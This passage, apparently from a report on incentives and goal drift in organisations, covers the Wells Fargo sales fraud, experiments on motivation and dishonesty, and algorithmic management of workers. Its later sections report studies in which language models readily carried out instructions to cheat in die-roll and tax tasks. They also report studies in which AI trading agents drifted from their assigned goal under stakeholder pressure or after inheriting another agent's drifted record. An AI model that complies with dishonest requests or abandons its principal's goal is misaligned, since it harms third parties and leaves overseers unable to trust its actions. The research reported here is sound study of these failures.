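Some employees then also manipulated the funding rate. They moved a customer's money into a new account, sometimes one the customer hadn't authorised, to make it look as if the customer had funded it. Others put in their own money and took it out again. To protect their customer satisfaction scores, some employees replaced customers' telephone numbers so that the bank's surveyors couldn't reach them. One branch lost at least 192 numbers this way.

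The head of the bank's Arizona region treated the minimum standard for quality as a goal. She advised a district manager to keep the funding rate above the required 87.5%, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. So in Arizona, the standard did little more than limit how many unfunded accounts a branch could sell.

Wells Fargo's figure for products per household was misleading even without fraud. Consultants for the bank's directors found that removing all the unfunded accounts and the potentially unauthorised ones never changed the figure by more than 0.04 in any quarter, when the average was about six. But the Department of Justice records that the bank's executives believed up to 10% of the products counted had gone unused for a year. The figure grew by 0.11 in 2013, of which 0.04 came from adding a new type of product to the count and the rest from products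 that had been inactive for at least a year. Most of the difference between the measure and its purpose therefore probably came from products that customers had agreed to but didn't use.

### How the bank handled the warnings

Senior leaders of the Community Bank knew about the misconduct by 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees at a branch in Colorado. It set up a task force that year, introduced training and changed its incentive plans. In 2004, an internal investigator reported that cases of sales manipulation had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. Another investigator wrote in 2005 that the problem was "spiraling out of control".

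The bank generally responded by firing the people it caught. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the number per employee nearly tripled. In late 2013, the chief executive learned that the bank was firing about 1% of the Community Bank's staff each year for such misconduct. He and other leaders took this as a good sign because it seemed to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly, but the 1% included only the people the bank had caught that year.

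Regional managers also told the Community Bank's leaders that the targets were too high. The leaders generally dismissed these objections as attempts to negotiate easier targets. They had some reason to suspect this, since managers benefit from easier targets even when the current ones are reasonable. But the leaders could have checked the objections against the funding rate and the investigation records, which regional managers had no similar incentive to make look worse.

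The leaders could have changed the targets and replaced the proxy, but they had their own reasons not to. Growth in products per household affected some executives' pay and supported the bank's claims to investors. In October 2012, the division's risk officer asked why its head was drawing up a plan that "we know isn't attainable". A colleague replied that the head was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

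The board of directors received late and incomplete information about the problem. Managers didn't report sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014. The directors didn't learn that the bank had fired about 5,300 people until it settled with regulators in September 2016. That month, the bank announced it would abolish product sales targets, 14 years after the firings in Colorado.

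### The scale and cost

Estimates of the number of suspected unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo grew as investigators examined more years. The bank's first analysis covered May 2011 to July 2015 and found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that employees may have opened without permission and funded with customers' own money, according to an order from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2016). Including credit cards, the total was more than two million. In 2017, the bank extended the period to January 2009–September 2016, refined its method and raised its estimate to 3.5 million suspected cases.

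About 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts had incurred fees, and the bank refunded $6.1 million under this review. It agreed to pay penalties of $185 million in 2016 and $3 billion in 2020, and its stock market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the 2016 settlements. The Federal Reserve restricted the bank's growth in 2018, lifted that limit in 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of its enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

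Customers lost money to the fees, and the bank admitted that it had also damaged some people's credit ratings and misused their personal information. Its managers seldom assessed these harms when they fired an employee, because they treated the misconduct mainly as a breach of the bank's own rules.

### What one failure cannot establish

Wells Fargo is well documented because it failed so badly. An organisation with similar targets but no scandal would not have attracted a comparable investigation, so this case can't show how often high targets lead to fraud. The directors' report describes sales targets as not necessarily harmful.

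Comparisons with other organisations can also change how important a cause appears. In a comparison using 2010 data, Wells Fargo lost 33% of its tellers in a year, while other financial companies lost 28%. High turnover may have contributed to inexperience and poor conduct at Wells Fargo, but it was common at companies that didn't have the same scandal.

Comparing regions within the bank is more informative. California and Arizona had unusually many accounts that employees appeared to have funded themselves, even after allowing for the number of staff. Witnesses described especially intense pressure from some managers there. Since the main incentive plans applied across the bank, differences in pay are unlikely to explain the pattern. But the bank didn't assign managers to regions at random, and regions may have differed in their customers, their past growth or how readily colleagues reported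 misconduct.

The bank's records of misconduct are also limited, in that they are better evidence of how misconduct happened than of how common each cause was. The directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 cases that ended in dismissal or resignation, but they did not choose the cases at random and deliberately included many managers. Every case involved somebody the bank had investigated, and an employee accused of fraud has good reason to blame pressure from above.

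Some practices spread among employees. A branch manager on the East Coast had learned while working on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account. Other employees learned from colleagues or managers how to manipulate customer information. This fits the threshold model of norms, though nobody measured how much each employee's conduct depended on what others did.

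### Whether money changes motives

Incentives might also change what people care about. Economists and psychologists call it "crowding out" when a payment or fine weakens a reason people already had for behaving well.

The best-known field study of this concerns parents rather than employees. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. They recorded lateness for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. The number of late parents rose significantly after the fine began and didn't fall when the centres removed it.

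A common explanation is that the fine turned extra care into a service parents could buy, so they felt less guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Lateness stayed high after the fine ended, which suggests that this change in attitude lasted.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty may change what people know. Before the fine, parents could not be sure what would happen if they were often late. The teacher might complain, or the centre might refuse to keep the child. They learned from the small fine that the centre regarded lateness as a minor matter, and removing the fine would not make them forget this. On this explanation, parents may have cared about the teacher as much as before, and only their beliefs about the consequences changed.

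The study therefore can't establish that the fine changed parents' motives. It also tested only one small fine. A fine of several hundred shekels might well have reduced lateness, even if it also weakened parents' sense of obligation.

Later research suggests that payments don't usually reduce effort overall. In *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers without a bonus averaged 1,521 points. A bonus of one cent per 1,000 points, small enough that it might have been expected to crowd out effort, raised the average to 1,883. In a 2013 review of field studies of blood donation, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that 18 of 19 types of reward increased donations.

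These results limit the claim about crowding out but don't refute it. A payment can weaken a person's original motive and still increase effort, if the money adds more effort than the weakened motive takes away. Pressing keys is also a tedious task that few people would do out of duty. To find out whether a motive has weakened, researchers need to observe people after the payment ends and check that they haven't simply learned something from the payment.

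### Whether a workplace changes its members

Employees may also adopt the standards of their workplace. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered questions about their jobs, and the rest about their leisure time. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that every winning toss could earn about $20.

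Nobody could tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports of the coin tosses should average 50% wins. Bankers who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, and those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%. If the excess over 50% came entirely from lying, the bankers thinking about work misreported about 16% of their losing tosses. The researchers found no comparable effect among people in other industries.

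The difference of 6.6 percentage points is modest for a study of this size. If everybody had been honest, chance would typically have produced a difference of about 2.8 points between two groups of 64. A difference more than twice that is unlikely to be luck, but a single experiment could easily overstate the effect.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the test with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), they reported that thinking about work didn't make these bankers significantly more dishonest. The original effect may have been specific to one bank or its part of the industry, or partly due to chance. Neither study supports a general claim that banking makes people dishonest.

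Even the original result concerns a temporary change. The bankers had the same employment history whichever questions they answered, and those who thought about leisure were close to honest. This fits goal-framing theory, in which the questions about work acted as a cue. To show that years in a bank change employees' values, researchers would need to test people before they join and again later.

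### Hiring and reminders of purpose

An organisation could try to prevent drift by hiring people who already care about its purpose, but good pay and career prospects may attract people who care less. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues tested this when Zambia's government recruited for a new community health post. The government advertised the post's career opportunities in some districts and emphasised service to the community in others. Everyone hired did the same job on the same terms, so differences in their later work came from who had applied and been chosen rather than from different incentives at work.

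*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020) reports that the career advertisements attracted some applicants who cared less about helping others, but these tended to be the less able applicants, whom the recruiters rejected. The applicants the recruiters hired were more able than the other group and cared as much about the community. These hires visited more households, and child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served.

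The result depended on careful selection. In an experiment in Uganda, Erika Deserranno found that advertising higher earnings for village health promoters discouraged applicants who were more committed to helping others. An employer that can't identify commitment, or has too few applicants to be selective, may therefore hire less committed workers, a problem that Zambia's recruiters avoided.

Employers can also try to strengthen the commitment of existing staff. In *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, Muhammad Yasir Khan compared this with performance pay among community health workers in Pakistan. Supervisors emphasised the health service's mission to some workers, while others could earn a bonus. The bonus improved the work it rewarded, but emphasising the mission improved a wider range of work, including tasks that the bonus left out. This is a promising way round the multitask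 problem, because employees can see why a task matters even if their employer doesn't measure it. However, reminders may work by drawing attention to a purpose that workers already share, so they may do less where that commitment has gone.

More recent evidence suggests that an exercise of this kind can also change who stays at a company. For *Meaning at Work* (2025), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues invited randomly selected white-collar employees at a multinational to a workshop about what gave their work meaning. Some weaker performers left afterwards, and performance improved among those who remained. If the researchers had compared only average performance before and after the workshop, they could have mistaken the effect of the departures for a change in individual employees.

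### Separating changed goals from changed incentives and staff

The same problem arises whenever an organisation's behaviour changes. Suppose unneeded accounts rise from 10% to 20% of a branch's sales over three years. Of every 100 employees, 60 stay throughout, and their rate rises from 10% to 14%. The other 40, whose rate was also 10%, leave, and their replacements have a rate of 29%.

| Source of the change | Calculation | Contribution (percentage points) |
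|---|---|---|
| Employees who stayed | 60% × (14 − 10) | 2.4 |
| Replacement of those who left | 40% × (29 − 10) | 7.6 |
| Total | | 10 |

Replacement accounts for most of the increase, but this doesn't prove that the branch hired less honest people. New employees may have had harder targets or less training. An employer could separate the effects of hiring and incentives by varying the advertisement but giving all recruits the same conditions, as in Zambia. It could also randomly assign different targets to similar recruits.

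The increase among those who stayed could come from a change in either their goals or their incentives. If the branch restored the original targets and their behaviour returned to normal, incentives would be the likelier cause. If their behaviour did not return to normal, their goals might have changed, but they might also have learned that nobody checked. The day-care study has the same ambiguity. A better test would be to observe employees when their targets no longer matter and they have nothing useful to learn about detection, such as when they make anonymous decisions that affect a customer but not their own pay.

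In Wells Fargo's recovery, these causes are hard to separate after the event. The funding rate rose from below 80% in 2012 to above 95% in 2016, which is consistent with employees responding to easier targets. But the bank also increased monitoring, and it lost at least 30% of the Community Bank's staff every year from 2011 to 2015. If all employees had been equally likely to leave, only about a third of those present at the end of 2012 would have remained three years later.

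Most of the experiments described here were too short to detect a slow change in goals. The day-care fines ran for 12 weeks, the test at the car dealerships for four months and the coin-tossing test for a single session. A direct test of Herzog and colleagues' theory of decay would need to measure the same employees' goals repeatedly over several years while their pay and targets stayed the same, and none of the studies did this.

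## Studies of people who work with or under automated systems

Software adds parties to the relationship between an employer and an employee. A designer decides what the software optimises, and a manager decides how to use it and how much work to expect. The employee supplies its data, checks its decisions or follows its instructions. Each of these people can change what is best for the others to do, even if nobody's goals change.

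### How one party's decision changes the others' choices

Suppose the software at the claims office begins to suggest a decision on every claim. The employee needs 20 minutes to check a suggestion and 5 minutes to accept it without checking. The software is wrong on 10% of claims, and she corrects every error on the claims she checks. She can check 24 claims in an 8-hour day, but the manager bought the software to save time, so he raises her target.

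| Daily target | Claims checked | Accepted unchecked | Errors missed | Suggestions left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 48 | 16 | 32 | 3.2 | 97% |
| 60 | 12 | 48 | 4.8 | 98% |

The designer sees only how often she leaves a suggestion unchanged. That rate rises from 90% to 98%, so the software appears to be improving though it hasn't changed. If he trains the next version on her final decisions, it will learn some of the current version's errors as correct answers. The manager may use the same figure to justify an even higher target.

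The designer could instead make her checks more useful. At a target of 60, the software makes six errors a day. If it marked the 12 claims with its lowest confidence scores, and five of the errors were among them, she would miss only one.

She also has a reason not to share her knowledge with the software. Her corrections help it do more of her job, so she faces a version of the ratchet effect in which good work could eventually lead to her losing that job. Some employers collect this knowledge directly. According to Black Enterprise's *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (2026), Meta told thousands of US employees that software on their computers would record clicks and keystrokes to help train AI agents. The article also cites a survey by the consultancy Adaptavist, in which 35% of 4,000 knowledge workers said they were withholding knowledge because they feared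 AI would replace them. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't measure how much useful knowledge employers lost.

Anthropic found similar resistance when it interviewed people at 58 of its business customers. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* reports that when executives imposed automation on a workflow, the experts they needed to set it up sometimes resisted, and some automations failed or remained fragile. Anthropic didn't interview companies that had given up Claude, where resistance may have been stronger.

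### Freelancers and a hidden score

Software can also judge workers in place of a manager. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on an online labour platform that scored them with an algorithm they couldn't inspect. He spent more than three years interviewing people, collecting archival data and observing the platform as a registered user.

The freelancers could see their scores but not the criteria behind them, and couldn't predict when the criteria would change. Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage". Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had recently fallen.

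His dissertation, *Invisible cages*, describes some of the freelancers' behaviour as "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether an action had affected their success. Suppose each job's score varies by about 5 points for reasons a freelancer can't see, and replying to clients faster adds 1 point. She would need about 200 jobs with fast replies and 200 with slow ones before the effect was twice the difference that chance would typically produce, and the platform might change the formula before then.

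The platform had reasons to hide its criteria. It introduced the algorithm to distinguish more meaningfully between freelancers, and workers can easily game a published criterion, as Wells Fargo's employees did with the funding rate. But a freelancer who can't tell what the score rewards may spend her effort on the wrong things, even if she wants exactly what the platform wants.

The platform could also respond to workers' adaptations more easily than workers could respond to its changes. Users had unwittingly agreed to the opaque algorithms when they accepted the terms of service. Rahman (2024) explains in *Inside the Invisible Cage* that employers can use algorithms to change the rules without notice, explanation or a way to appeal. Workers who depended on the platform for their income couldn't easily leave.

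Interviews and observation are good evidence of how freelancers understood their scores, but they can't show whether hiding the criteria got clients better work. That would require comparing these freelancers with similar ones who could see the criteria.

### Letting a machine cheat

The way people give instructions to software can affect how honest they are. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this effect.

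In the basic task, a participant sees the result of a die roll and reports it, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Over ten rolls, a participant who reports honestly earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a 6 earns 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

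| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported their own rolls | 95% |
| Machine: participants stated what to report for each of the six results | About 75% |
| Machine: participants chose one of three sets of example reports (honest, sometimes too high, or always 6) | About 50% |
| Machine: participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

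In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

The exact percentages are hard to compare across methods because the methods offered different choices. The dial had seven settings, for example, but there were only three sets of example reports. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The dial results also held when the team changed the labels at its two ends, so the wording of the original labels doesn't explain them.

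Honest reporting fell from 95% to 75% when participants wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the act of reporting may itself make dishonesty easier. Vague instructions can't explain the fall, because these participants had to spell out every lie.

### Gaining from misconduct without requesting it

Köbis and colleagues explain the larger effects of the dial and the example reports by people's moral reluctance to cheat, which includes not wanting to see themselves as dishonest. Suppose a participant would give up 40 cents to avoid telling a machine to lie, but only 10 cents to avoid turning a dial towards profit. Always reporting a 6 earns her an extra 25 cents on average. She will therefore write honest rules but turn the dial if she has one, even though how much she cares about money and honesty hasn't changed.

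The same thing can happen in the claims office. A manager might refuse to order the software to wear claimants down with repeated requests for documents. But if he tells it to minimise payments, it may learn to make such requests because they reduce payouts. He then gains from the misconduct and can honestly say that he never chose the method. Köbis and colleagues cite a real case in which ride-sharing software set to maximise profit urged drivers to relocate, which artificially created surge pricing.

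A vague goal also makes it harder for others to judge the manager. A manager who wanted the misconduct may have given the same instruction as one who never foresaw it. They may differ only in whether they change the instruction once they see what the software does.

People can also get misconduct done for them by choosing an agent that has behaved dishonestly before. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants past die-roll reports by different agents. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An insurer could buy whichever program had paid out the least elsewhere, without asking how it kept payouts low.

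### Refusals by people and by machines

An instruction to cheat does no harm if the agent refuses, so Köbis and colleagues compared human and machine agents. They had 390 participants write instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language and recruited 975 others to carry out such instructions. The machine agents were large language models, at first GPT-4 and later also GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

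Participants said that about a quarter of the instructions they wrote asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. When asked to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%, whereas many of the human agents reported honestly, even though they lost money by disobeying.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants earned money and then declared it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. Participants told machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they told people to declare (85.0%). Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

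In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the human agents who refused in the tax task were directly misaligned, but they were socially aligned because they protected the Red Cross. An institution that replaces such employees with obedient software removes a safeguard, even if its managers are as honest as before.

Köbis and colleagues tested whether a warning could restore honesty. They wrote a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request.

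The outright ban worked best at the end of the request. In the tax task, the specific reminder had no clear effect when it was in the standing instructions. Outright bans are hard to use widely because somebody has to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a rule against it. The manager who wants the software to minimise payments would have to ban repeated document requests, which he has no reason to do.

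GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to restrain. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates may not apply to current systems. The findings about people depend less on the model, because in the first two studies they concern participants' choices rather than a language model's behavior. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim ignorance of what the machine will do. They also suggest that people do such tasks themselves by default, and 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax tasks said they would prefer to do so in future.

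### A target to double output

Many employers now set targets for AI use or for the output they expect from it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one such target at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

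| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in lines of code | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, but output changed little when the mandate began. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, AI use multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling came from changes across the company that they could not attribute to an individual's AI use.

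AI's contribution is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The baseline model gives an average gain of 42% after adoption. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give gains of 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant. He et al. argue that these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to the passage of time. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most employers should expect.

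He and colleagues found evidence that developers had not met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, which would have resembled salespeople timing their deals to suit a commission scheme. The typical pull request grew, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The target left out code review, and reviewers kept up partly by checking less, like the claims employee with a higher target. The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% before the mandate to about 32% by April 2026.

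The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were reading less of the code. The reversal rate also doesn't measure how much of the code works now but will be hard to maintain.

The number of pull requests is an even weaker measure of value, because a faulty change and its repair count as two pull requests while a correct change counts as one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues couldn't tell how many repaired old faults and how many repaired new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features, though they describe this check as coarse. They had no measure of the new features' value to customers.

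Output also has to be weighed against the money and staff time it takes. Monthly spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now* describes a company whose staff saved 11 hours a week with AI but spent 6.4 hours feeding it data and correcting its work, for a net saving of 4.6 hours.

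He and his colleagues also recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of reviews. Reviewing would then count toward reviewers' targets, though they could meet a target for the number of comments by writing trivial ones.

### Surveys of employees who undermine AI

Employees may also resist their employer's plans for AI. The most widely repeated figure comes from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. It announced in 2026 that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, "admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy".

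Writer's examples of sabotage include entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. These acts have little in common. An employee who refuses AI is resisting the strategy, but one who uses an unapproved tool may like AI so much that the company's version seems inadequate. *AI Backlash and Sabotage Inside Companies* (Shein, 2025) reports that 35% of employees in the previous year's survey were paying for AI tools they preferred.

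The figures are also hard to reconcile. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but only 29% admitted to any sabotage. Some of those employees evidently did not regard it as sabotage, or the two questions were worded differently.

Writer's 2025 survey gives a better idea of how common deliberate obstruction is. It put sabotage at 31%, but The Star's *Survey* (2025) reports that 27% of employees admitted to low-level acts such as using a tool the company hadn't approved. Only about one in ten admitted to more active obstruction. Even that category was broad, since Writer's list, quoted in Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage* (2025), includes refusing AI training as well as tampering with performance metrics and producing poor work on purpose.

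The fall from 31% to 29% means little. The 2025 survey covered 800 employees in the United States, and the 2026 survey covered 1,200 in several countries. Even if both had been random samples of the same population, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 points. The 2026 survey also included only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it left out anyone who refused to use it at all.

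Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports that 30% of the self-described saboteurs, or about 9% of all employees surveyed, cited fear for their jobs. Other reasons included their company's poorly executed strategy (26%) and security risks (28%), and an employee who avoids an insecure tool may be protecting the company.

Writer has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform that promises central control over how employees use AI. This is a reason to want the exact questions and an independent check, though it doesn't make the figure false. Later accounts have stated the claim more strongly. For example, People Matters' *3 in 10 employees admit sabotaging AI adoption at work, report finds* presents it as a finding that employees had deliberately obstructed AI adoption.

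Other companies' surveys had different results. Omni Calculator found that 26% of 918 employed Americans had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in 14 countries in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand at least once in the previous 30 days, possibly only because the tool didn't suit a particular task. ITPro reports that Culture Amp polled 112,000 people and concluded that the workforce was not resisting change. Respondents complained mainly that leaders hadn't explained what the AI was for. Culture Amp sells software for employee surveys, so it may benefit commercially from this finding.

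The polling company Gallup provides stronger evidence about why people don't use AI. In February 2026 it surveyed 23,717 US employees, drawn at random from a panel that represents the population, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points (Fortune, 2026). Among employees who had AI available but never used it, 46% preferred to keep working as they did, 43% had concerns about privacy, security or compliance, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI and 39% didn't believe it could help with their work (Kemp, *AI in the Workplace*).

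Employees who oppose AI on ethical grounds have different goals, but a belief that AI can't help is a difference in information. If that belief is wrong, a good demonstration might change it. Gallup asked about not using AI, which is different from undermining it. None of these independent results confirms or refutes Writer's 29% figure.

Employers could instead look at usage records, as He and colleagues did, but employees may have reasons to make them misleading. In Writer's survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off people who can't or won't use AI. Only 27% of employees thought refusing could get them fired, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*. As more employees learn of the threat, some will probably use AI where it doesn't help, which would make usage a worse measure of their support for the employer's plans.

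## Experiments on whether an AI agent keeps its assigned goal

An AI agent may also move away from the goal its employer gave it, even if nobody retrains it. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and these usually stay fixed once the model is in use. But the agent's next action also depends on its context, the text it currently has to work from. This includes standing instructions (the system prompt), user requests, documents and a record of the agent's earlier actions. As the context grows or changes, the same model can start to make different choices.

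### How behaviour changes without retraining

Suppose the claims office gives an AI agent all its simple claims and instructs it to settle each one correctly. Once a few hundred quick approvals make up most of its record, the agent may continue the pattern, because its underlying model was trained to continue text. A manager's messages about the backlog may compete with the standing instructions. The agent may also write notes for later sessions, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it noted that surveyors' reports rarely change a decision, that advice would influence later sessions that did not include the claims behind it.

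*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal dominating the overall task. For example, an agent might keep searching for information it already has, or an agent that checks answers might reject correct ones because its role is to accept only what is beyond doubt. This resembles Merton's officials, who came to value rules for their own sake. But unlike an employee's years of experience, an agent's context can be deleted, which undoes the drift.

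### A simulated investment firm

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep a goal over a long task. Each agent managed a portfolio for a fictional investment firm and had to either maximise profit or minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, it received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other, so the researchers could judge an agent by its trades rather than by what it said about itself.

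In the pressure test, the agent spent 30 steps receiving emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news about more successful competitors. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. If the agent began to trade against its goal, it also received news articles praising the new strategy.

In the goal-switching test, the researchers instructed the agent to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once it had met a target. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The researchers then measured the agent's behaviour over ten more steps.

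The main score compares each test with an undisturbed run:

drift through action = share of budget spent on the right stocks when undisturbed − share spent on them in the test

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much larger the share of wrong stocks is in the final portfolio than in that of the undisturbed run. It detects agents that buy the right stocks but fail to sell the wrong ones. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and Arike and colleagues averaged them over 20 runs.

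When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, scored above 0.9 with the profit goal, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

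Some of this drift may have come from a reasonable reading of the instructions. An agent told only to maximise profit could take a stakeholder's email about pollution as evidence of what the firm now wants. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. If a clearer instruction removes the drift, the agent had probably misunderstood its principal's wishes rather than adopted a different goal.

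In the goal-switching test, clear instructions did not always prevent drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but increasingly kept the wrong ones it already held, which is drift through inaction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs and only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. In the runs that combined goal switching with pressure, both models were asked to state their goal at the end. GPT-4o mini stated the wrong goal in a large majority of these runs, and Sonnet never did.

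Arike and colleagues then tested what causes the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was generally much lower, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the models that drifted most in this test were not reliably the ones that had drifted most before.

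### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models, testing some with and without a reasoning step before each answer. They scored the agent's current holdings instead of its purchases so far:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (holdings in the right stocks − holdings in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

An agent with 60% of its budget in the right stocks, 20% in the wrong ones and the rest in cash would score 0.3. An agent can make up for earlier mistakes under this measure. If it spends its budget on the wrong stocks for two steps out of ten, then sells them all and buys the right ones, it ends with a score of 0, whereas the earlier measure would still count the two bad purchases.

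Every newer model kept to its goal for 30 steps under pressure alone, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had each model continue for ten more steps from the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Many of the models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift.

| Test in the trading simulation | Newer models that reliably followed the assigned goal |
|---|---|
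| Pressure alone | All of them |
| Continuing GPT-4o mini's record after pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini |
| Continuing its record after a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Continuing its record after a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| A user's message directly contradicts the standing goal | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini |

A claims office could create the same conditions by replacing its software with a better model and giving that model the old system's case log. The new model might have passed every test when tested without the log, but the log would contain hundreds of examples of the wrong behaviour.

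Most of the models that failed after a temporary goal had correctly identified the new goal. They invested new money in the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, although their instructions explicitly required them to use the total budget. Menon and colleagues separately tested whether vaguer instructions increased drift, using the pressured record. GPT-5 mini struggled to follow its goal when the instructions didn't say that the budget included existing holdings, but followed it consistently when they did. The clearer instructions helped the other models only slightly or not at all, so ambiguity doesn't explain much of their drift.

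How well a model obeyed its standing instructions in a direct conflict was also a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B came third in the direct test but readily continued GPT-4o mini's drift. An employer therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses a contradictory order will also resist a misleading record.

These results come from few runs. The pressured record came from a single run of GPT-4o mini, and Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment with ten different random seeds. A model that never failed in ten independent runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

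### When the assigned goal changes or is a bad one

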